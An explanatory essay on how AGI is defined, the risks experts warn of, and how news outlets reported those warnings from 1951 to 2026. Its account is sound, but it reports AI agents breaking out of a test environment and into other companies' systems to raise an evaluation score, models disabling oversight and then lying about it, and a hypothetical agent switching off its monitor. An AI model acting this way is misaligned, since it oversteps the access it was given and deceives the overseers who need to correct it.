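# Expert Warnings about Artificial General Intelligence and How the News Reports Them

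## Artificial general intelligence, its dangers, and how news about science is made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work about as well as a capable person. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does one thing. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, credits the term to the researcher Ben Goertzel, around 2007, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition by Mark Gubrud from ten years earlier. For a long time the idea interested only a few researchers, and much of their field thought them eccentric. Today company heads apply the term to their own products. Some of them, along with many academics, also tell the public that AGI is close, could be dangerous, and needs research and regulation. Most people probably hear these warnings through the news and know little about the subject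 beforehand. Todd puts the share of the public who know what "AGI" stands for at 10%.

### What AGI means depends on who defines it

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, included an economic definition of AGI in its 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition excludes systems that need a person to check each step.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead define AGI by cognitive ability. It must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which they measure by scoring an AI on ten equally weighted abilities. These come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on about a century of test results. An AI that scores 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27%. In October 2025, its GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for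 mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sets a much lower standard for AGI. He and Peter Norvig announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, as Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

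In October 2025, people could agree on the facts about GPT-5 and still disagree about whether AGI was near, because they defined AGI differently. Agüera y Arcas's definition implied that AGI had already existed for at least two years. GPT-5 scored a little over half on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, who thought a full score was unlikely within a year. Under OpenAI's charter, the answer depended on whether AI could do people's jobs. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could at that time reliably finish only some programming tasks of about half an hour, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts.

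Some theorists doubt that better wording would help. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed standard, since people differ so much in ability, schooling and tools. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the word "general", arguing that human thought is itself specialised, so a machine that matched it would not be general either. These objections seem right about strict definitions but less damaging than they look, since even a vague standard can be used to distinguish a chess program from a human colleague. A vague standard cannot support a predicted date for AGI, though, unless the speaker says which definition the date refers to.

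Speakers often don't say what they mean by AGI. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Researchers have no agreed test. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had seemed to be moving away from the word. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles that give AGI less space than the charter did.

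Astra's scores do not establish whether it is AGI. The model got 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, it scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the group behind that test, cautions that even a perfect result would not prove AGI. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model produced the solution and Astra formalised and checked it, so anyone who conflated the announcements would wrongly credit Astra with producing it.

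Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks. Musser treats generality and level of ability as two separate scales. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Many warnings connect the two through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better, so that progress speeds up. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to do this could come before or after AGI.

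### The dangers that the warnings name

Loss of control, which comes first in most of the warnings, means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Bengio and colleagues count only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, defines it more broadly as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An incident that engineers managed to halt could count only under the Panel's definition.

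An AI system can act against people's wishes if it has learned a goal that nobody meant to teach it. Researchers call such a system "misaligned". Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. For loss of control, a misaligned system would also need the ability to defeat oversight and a setting that gave it the opportunity. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems still lacked that ability. By September, Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, was saying that all three conditions had occurred together that summer, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

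A chatbot that invents a fact, or threatens its user, as one early model did, also does something its makers never intended. This differs from loss of control because the makers can still correct the chatbot or switch it off. The most severe danger is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Experts disagree sharply about it. Some find extinction plausible, while others hold that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

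Misuse happens when an AI system obeys a user who wants to do harm, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a power grid. Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and fraudsters use it in scams. The warnings are about misuse on a much larger scale. In 2025, several developers put extra safeguards on new models after they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. That is a much weaker claim than finding that the models would help, and the difference is easy to lose in a headline.

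In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, described the concentration of power as a small group gaining de facto control over the world's political and economic decisions. This could happen through a military coup aided by AI, but Hadshar also stresses slower routes that no single headline would report. AI surveillance is already a harm and may help such a group gain control, but a government that spies on its citizens can still lose an election or a court case. The fear about concentrated power is that elections and courts would no longer work as checks.

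Mass job loss differs from today's job losses mainly in breadth. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are "exposed" to AI, meaning only that AI could do or assist with some of their tasks. The losses researchers had measured by the end of 2025 were narrow. On one online platform, four months after ChatGPT came out, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, while national studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment. Economists who expect far greater losses usually assume AI that, unlike today's, does nearly every task better and more cheaply than a person.

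Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, false information, lost work and surveillance. People can document them case by case, even where nobody has good totals. The evidence for the larger dangers comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Those dangers may still be real, but much of the meaning of a research paper's findings depends on qualifiers such as "may" and "under these conditions".

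### Who counts as an expert

Academic researchers publish methods that others can check, and most have no product to sell. But they often cannot see inside the newest models, because developers withhold much of the relevant information. Staff at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, can see inside, but they work for the firm whose product they are judging and may not be free to say what they know. Chief executives know the plans, budgets and unreleased systems, though they raise money on the strength of what they say about them, and Huang's company sells the chips the whole industry runs on.

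Forecasters know trends, and one they rely on is the length of task that an agent can finish alone, which doubled about every seven months from 2019, according to Bengio and colleagues. A good forecaster knows how often such trends have changed before, but has no special knowledge of whether this one will. Campaigners understand laws and legislatures and can say what a proposed rule would do, but they have reached their conclusion before the interview. Critics are strongest on the record of earlier promises and on who is being hurt now. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, has criticised news organisations for hyping each AI boom without checking what they wrote during the last one.

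One person can belong to several of these groups. *A Definition of AGI* has Bengio, the critic Gary Marcus and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among its authors. Bengio also leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so a journalist who cites the definition, the report and the panel is relying partly on the same person's judgement each time.

People affected by AI seldom appear as experts. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) argue that researchers and developers miss risks outside their own experience, and that only users and affected communities notice some risks. Allaham and colleagues do credit investigative reporters with exposing the Dutch child benefit scandal and the problems of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending.

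### Frames, agendas and sources

The UN panel's brief shows how science news is usually made. The panel published the brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, and its press release offered ready-made quotations and interviews with members. IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026) was online the same night.

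An imaginary case makes it easier to see what an editor does with such material. Suppose a university team puts an AI agent in charge of a simulated company network and tells it to finish its task at all costs. In 12 of 200 runs, the agent switches off the program that monitors it. When the team takes away one of the agent's permissions, it does so only once. The team writes that the behaviour may carry over to real networks, that nobody yet knows whether it will, and that outside testers should examine such agents before release. Bengio and colleagues describe similar laboratory tests, in which models disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

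A frame is the angle of a news story, meaning what it selects and stresses, and so what problem, cause and remedy it suggests. "AI agents go on sale without outside safety tests" frames the imaginary paper as a story about corporate responsibility, in which the problem is lax companies and the remedy is inspection. An editor who preferred a story about machines in revolt could use the same 12 runs and leave readers thinking the remedy is to stop building the machines.

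In agenda-setting, the amount of coverage an issue gets changes how important people think it is, whatever they come to believe about it. Suppose a news outlet runs four days of special coverage on an AI agent that disabled its monitor. The fourth day adds nothing to the science, but by then some readers will rank runaway software among the country's serious problems without having formed a view on what to do about it. Allaham and colleagues think media portrayals matter most for new technologies like AI, which ordinary citizens have little direct experience with.

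Sourcing is the choice of whom to ask. "'Our agents are safe,' says AI firm after university test" reports the same paper through the company with the most to lose from it. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, finds that industry sources tend to lead coverage of AI, and cites Canadian research in which AI appears more as business news than as science. This may help explain why industry sources lead, since business reporters' contacts are mostly in business.

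### Four gaps between the research and the report

Complaints that the press "exaggerates" or "ignores" AI risk usually conflate four things that need to be judged separately, because a story can do well on one and badly on another. For example, an article may include all the researchers' caveats but leave out what they wanted done.

The *selection gap* is the difference between what researchers find and which findings get covered. In the imaginary case, a newspaper that reports the 12 runs but leaves out the permission that nearly eliminated the problem has reported nothing false. Nielsen relays independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's charge that stories about extinction divert attention from discrimination and environmental harm. Researchers also select what to cover. Bengio and colleagues included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact in their 2025 edition but dropped them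 in 2026 to concentrate on newer risks. News coverage can in turn affect research. The AI Incident Database, which researchers use to study AI's harms, relies heavily on newspaper articles, so a harm that no newspaper covered may be missing from the research as well.

The *certainty gap* concerns whether hedges survive in news coverage. The UN panel's brief does not predict severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable either. The IBTimes UK headline left out both hedges and described safeguards as "unravelling". That word came from an unhedged sentence in the panel's own press release, so the scientists are partly to blame, if anyone is. The same outlet also made a factual error, which is a separate problem from dropping hedges. Its summary line places the breach in "a Hugging Face security test", but OpenAI was running the evaluation,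 and Hugging Face was the company that the agents broke into. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* kept the finding that agents could not yet act alone for long enough to escape control, and the caveat that the effect on jobs was still unclear.

"Experts say" is the usual sign of an *attribution gap*, in which the view of one person or a few people is taken for that of a profession. After the release of Astra, Information Age ran *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), with a summary line that narrowed the experts to "Australian specialists". The headline is also ambiguous. It could mean that experts as a body reject the company's claim or that they disagree among themselves. Musser's interviews fit the second reading. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models have been AGI for years. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of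 the field, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn.

The last gap is the *remedy gap*, the difference between the measure the speaker asked for and the one, if any, that the audience hears about. The UN panel pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, all long familiar in aviation and medicine, but none of these appear in the IBTimes UK headline. A journalist can also add a remedy that nobody proposed. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, so the headline "Scientists demand AI ban" on a story about their report would be made up. A headline about the imaginary paper would more likely leave the remedy out. "Scientists fear rogue AI agents" would not tell readers that the team had asked for a modest measure, outside testing before release.

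## Public warnings and calls for rules, from 1951 to 2025

In 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped invent the computer, warned BBC listeners about intelligent machines but did not call for any action. Later speakers called first for research, then for a pause, and by 2025 for a ban. Reporters did not always mention these requests. They have tended to report the blunter ones more faithfully, perhaps because a ban is easier to fit into a headline than a research programme.

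### Forecasts that asked for little, 1951 to 1970

In "Can Digital Computers Think?", first aired by the BBC on 15 May 1951, Turing said that people might keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that, if it came at all, it would almost certainly be within a thousand years. In a second talk that year, he expected machines to "take control" at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) reads the talks as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their own position, but also thinks Turing sincerely believed such machines were possible. He complains that most interpreters either turn Turing into Dr Frankenstein or treat the remarks as polite humour. News reporting did not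 cause these readings, since Turing spoke on air in his own words.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, had less control over how the public heard about his work. His Navy-funded perceptron was a simple network of artificial nerve cells that learned to sort images. On 8 July 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the device eventually to walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence". Five days later the paper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1961) compared the popular press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and singled out an Oklahoma headline, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". He insisted that the perceptron was a model of the brain, not an attempt to build artificial intelligence.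 The prediction in the Times, however, came from the Navy. Rosenblatt also attributed some of his colleagues' hostility to the lack of mathematical rigour in his own early reports.

In 1949 The New York Times invited Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), to describe the coming machine age. Its Sunday editor disliked the draft and asked for another, which Wiener wrote but the paper never printed. Wiener's *The Machine Age* (1949) lay in the archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) until a researcher found it in 2012.

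Wiener (1960) made a more exact argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in Science. Draughts programs that learned from past games could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. A learning machine may also act faster than its owner can understand, so the owner may find out too late that it needs stopping. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt should check that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". He wanted scientists to imagine where the new techniques might lead, but he proposed no law. In its summary line, the journal described his argument accurately (learning machines "may develop unforeseen strategies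 at rates that baffle their programmers") but left out his appeal to scientists.

In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which would design a better one still. Writers often quote Good's line that such a machine is the last invention people need ever make. According to an article at Gizmodo, they almost always drop the end of the sentence, which requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also drop the paper's opening: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Without both parts, Good's argument for building the machine soon can be mistaken for a warning against building it.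 Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that Good pushed back his guess for when the machine would arrive, from 1978 when writing in 1962 to about 1994, give or take ten years, when writing in 1970.

Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT, may never have made the best-known forecast of the period. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine feature about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted him as expecting a machine with an average person's general intelligence "in from three to eight years". At the time, Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview he called the quotation "made up". The article contains clear errors. Darrach gave Turing's first name as Ronald and misspelt the name of the robot, which was Shakey. He also claimed that with the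 right equipment and instructions it could explore the moon for months, but according to a history that Muehlhauser cites, it could barely navigate a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of the robot, said that the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

Minsky, however, had a reputation for being provocative. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) recalls that when he was preparing to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate told him not to use anything outrageous unless Minsky said it three times. The evidence still favours Minsky's denial but does not settle the matter.

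Darrach also wrote that the other researchers he consulted "all agreed" such a machine would come, and that many said they needed only 15 years. But in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reports, 42% expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years. According to Darrach, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert believed that people would have to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival. Life's editors instead printed in large type the line about machines that might keep us as pets.

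### A request for research, 2014 to 2017

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote an article for The Independent with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They warned that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that "little serious research" on the risks went on outside four non-profit institutes, and asked readers to consider what could be done now to improve the odds. The University of Cambridge (2014) summarised the article as a call for more research. The newspaper's headline named only Hawking and then mentioned *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas, which the article also discussed in its opening.

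In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute repeated the request for research in an open letter with many more signatories. Tegmark had co-founded the institute, a non-profit, to reduce existential risk. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends "expanded research" on making AI systems do what people want, and attaches a list of projects in fields from economics and law to computer security. It doesn't mention extinction, propose a law or suggest that anyone slow down. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, lists just over 70 initial signatories. The total later reached 11,251. Signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yoshua Bengio, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, and Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory.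 Some of them later disagreed sharply about how dangerous AI is, but they could all support a request for research.

News outlets presented the letter very differently. In The Independent, Griffin's (2015) *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research* put the letter's request in the headline, above a picture from the film *I, Robot*. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), on the science site Phys.org, paired an equally sober text with a photograph of a humanoid robot at a trade fair. The headline of the BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* nearly reversed the letter's meaning, since the signatories wanted research to grow, but the article described their aim correctly. At the technology site CNET, Statt (2015) began *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave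 mankind", but conceded that it was decades away. IFLScience wrote in a picture caption that the signatories were acting to prevent "the creation of terminators".

Some people objected at once. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused journalists of chasing traffic and of repeatedly quoting Musk and Hawking, neither of them an AI researcher. Kambhampati (2015), in *Don't think of a Killer Robot*, told a conference panel that much of the public debate had become about "stopping evil AI", and that AI researchers were mostly reacting to the coverage when they should have been shaping it. These complaints are fair to CNET and IFLScience but less fair to The Independent and Phys.org, which reported the request in their text and departed from it only in their pictures.

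On 15 January Musk promised $10 million for research grants to carry out the request, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, noted at the time. In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers published a second letter, which asked for a ban on autonomous weapons. Musk, Hawking and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had all signed the January letter, signed this one too. The campaign's *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists 1,821 articles about the second letter. A picture of an armed robot suited this letter. Readers who saw the same famous names and similar pictures in both rounds of stories could easily have thought that the experts had wanted a weapons ban all along.

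In January 2017 the institute gathered researchers again, at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles for AI. Some concerned research funding and cooperation between developers. In others, the researchers went further than the 2015 research letter, calling for nations to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons and for developers to put strict safety and control measures on any AI that could recursively improve itself. The principles were voluntary, with no deadline and nobody to enforce them.

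### From a pause to regulation, 2023 and 2024

One of those principles holds that people should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources". The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) quoted this principle and said that nobody was following it. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The letter also asked for binding rules, including new regulators, audits of AI systems, and liability for the harm they cause, but the pause got nearly all the attention.

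The organisers had to correct misunderstandings within days. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that they had not asked anyone to halt all AI research or to withdraw products already on sale. The New York Times headline, "Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I., Citing 'Profound Risks to Society'", reported the request but left out its limits. That omission is reasonable in a headline, where space is short, but not in a whole article. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, gave both the GPT-4 threshold and the six-month duration in its first sentence.

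No lab paused. By September more than 30,000 people had signed the letter, and Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected the letter to stop them. Writing for the institute a year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) said in *The Pause Letter* that it had started a global debate. If publicity was much of the purpose, headlines with "pause" and "Musk" worked fairly well for the organisers, even where they blurred what the organisers wanted paused.

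Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023. The New York Times reported this under the headline "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". Hinton told the paper that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. He also said that companies shouldn't scale the technology up further until they knew whether they could control it, which the headline didn't mention. The same day, he publicly objected to what he took to be the article's implication, that he had left in order to criticise Google, but he didn't dispute the warning. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly.

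At the end of that month, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence of twenty-two words, stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were among the signatories. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) reports that the sentence was short because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". The New York Times ran the story as "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". The statement proposed no remedy for the headline to include, although Altman had already asked Congress to regulate his industry.

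The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which has covered threats to civilisation since 1945, published a short article about the statement. The article also quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who thinks such alarms distract from harm the companies do now. The Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, told Columbia Journalism Review that the warnings would be useful if they got governments to begin "crafting management regimes" for AI.

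The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, moved in the same direction with *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). In October 2023, the institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter asking for three specific US policies, with "AI licensing" in its title. Four months later, the institute joined The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen, in a letter urging world leaders to act on "ungoverned AI" as well as the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons. That letter has 2,672 signatures, fewer than a tenth of the number the pause letter gathered in six months.

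In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs, 11 of them from OpenAI, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid staff to criticise them over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent body, and not to punish people who go public when those routes fail. They did not ask for rules on AI systems themselves. The New York Times headline, "OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance", left out these requests, but the line beneath it mentioned protection for whistle-blowers.

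### Binding limits, 2025

The first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. Thirty governments had backed it after a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Bengio chaired its group of 96 experts. Like the 2026 edition, it recommended no policy. The Guardian published a guide to the report's findings on jobs, the climate, cyberwar and other subjects. A guide suits a report that makes no recommendations, but readers can ignore it more easily than a demand.

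*AI 2027*, published in April, is a month-by-month story about the near future. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and signed the "right to warn" letter, wrote it with four co-authors. In the story, AI systems take over AI research at a leading American company in 2027, and progress speeds up enormously. The story has two endings, one in which the company races on against China and the AI eventually kills everyone, and another in which the company's leaders slow down and keep control. The authors said they were forecasting and not recommending either ending. The New York Times headlined its article "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead". The scenario's title caused more confusion than the coverage did, because people who knew only the title would take 2027 as a firm date. It was the year the authors thought most likely at the time, and their median estimates were somewhat later.

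In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California made a far more drastic request, for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, and that one built with today's methods would kill everyone. Their proposal would make it illegal to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The New York Times profiled Yudkowsky as "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom" who "Wants to Shut It All Down". The second phrase is a fair summary of his request, though he probably wouldn't have chosen the first to describe himself.

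Days later, as world leaders met at the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. The call did not specify these limits. The Verge presented it as an alarm about the lack of international policy on AI, emphasizing governments rather than killer machines.

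The widest coalition formed on 22 October behind the Statement on Superintelligence, also from the Future of Life Institute. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in". An email newsletter from the institute names Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signatories, as well as Steve Bannon, Mary Robinson and the musician Grimes.

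All the outlets compared here put some version of the request in the headline. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) gave the condition as technology that is "reliably safe and controllable", but omitted the requirement for scientific consensus that it is. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with Prince Harry but quoted the consensus condition in its second paragraph. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) called the prohibition "a pause" in its opening sentence, and TechCentral.ie's *'Godfathers' of modern AI join call for cooling off of superintelligence research* (2025) called it a "cooling-off period".

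A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement did not call for a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The softer wording has some basis, since a ban that can be lifted resembles a long pause. But a six-month pause ends automatically, while the ban in the statement would stay in place until somebody had persuaded both the scientists and the public to lift it.

Headlines reported the call for a ban more faithfully than they had reported the request in the research letter of January 2015. Of the four headlines about the earlier letter, those in The Independent and Phys.org included its request, one nearly reversed it, and CNET's mentioned protecting mankind instead. Eight headlines are too few to prove a trend, and a ban is easier to report than a list of research priorities.

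The published number of signatories depended on the date. AFP reported more than 700 on the first day, and TechCentral.ie more than 850 on the second. The Center for AI Safety soon reported more than 50,000 and the organisers almost 65,000, and by September 2026 the institute's website showed 134,015. Members of the public account for most of that growth, so a story that described everyone in the later totals as an expert would be badly wrong.

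Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the call for a prohibition, but the heads of the largest labs did not. Hassabis and Altman, whose companies were trying to build the technology it would forbid, were among those who did not sign. Both had signed the 2023 statement that called reducing AI risk "a global priority", and Hassabis had also signed the 2015 letter calling for research.

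## The warnings of 2026 and how they were reported

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, published a request that the industry slow down. Less than a year earlier, he and the heads of the other largest labs had not signed the call for a prohibition. In June, Anthropic had asked only for the means to slow down later if that became necessary, and in July employees across the industry had asked for the same. Journalists reported both as calls for a slowdown, so people who followed the news that summer might have thought Amodei's request was not new.

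### An option to slow down

On 4 June Anthropic wrote in a blog post that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of frontier AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the sentence and added that the company had promised to help build the systems for a credible pause, without being more specific. The newspaper also reported OpenAI's view that no single lab or company should decide the pace. Semafor began its item by saying that Anthropic had "called for a slowdown in global AI development", and quoted the milder sentence further down.

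OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least one other company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that developers "may have to pace" their work so society could keep up.

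A week later, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph open letter. The signatories think AI companies may be close to automating AI research. They say nobody knows how much this would speed up progress, but AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. They argue that society might then need more time, but no company or country will slow down alone, so they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, stressed that the letter was a call for preparation, "not a call to change the pace of development now" (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

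Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. According to a count that Mowshowitz relays, the first 1,095 signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made up about 4% of the three companies' combined staff, and those from Anthropic made up nearly 10% of its staff.

6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by the Philadelphia station, misstated the request in its headline and first sentence, which said staff had "urged the US government to slow the pace" of AI. The second sentence quoted the actual request. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also had a wrong headline but a correct opening. The Next Web and Fortune avoided the mistake by adding a few words. The Next Web's headline for Stan's (2026) *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* said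 the employees wanted "a way to slow AI down". In Fortune, Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* said they wanted tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stated explicitly that the employees had not called for a stop or a pause. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, a Reuters text in a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted the request in full.

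CNN's mistake is understandable, because at least one signatory did call for a slowdown. Signatories could add personal comments, and Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Dean Ball, who also signed, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be needed. The organisers had worded the letter so that both could sign it, and Mowshowitz thinks they left it ambiguous on purpose. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that they were "softpedaling" a level of danger that would get any bridge closed at once. CNN's headline went further than the letter and attributed something close to Gao's opinion to a thousand of his colleagues.

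The word "pace" made the warnings harder to understand, since few people outside the industry use it this way. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compares pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car, at least until somebody knows how to turn it off.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had meanwhile proposed something more concrete, an international standards body that would help set protocols for new AI models. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it. The CNN story covered the proposal in one sentence near the end.

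### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

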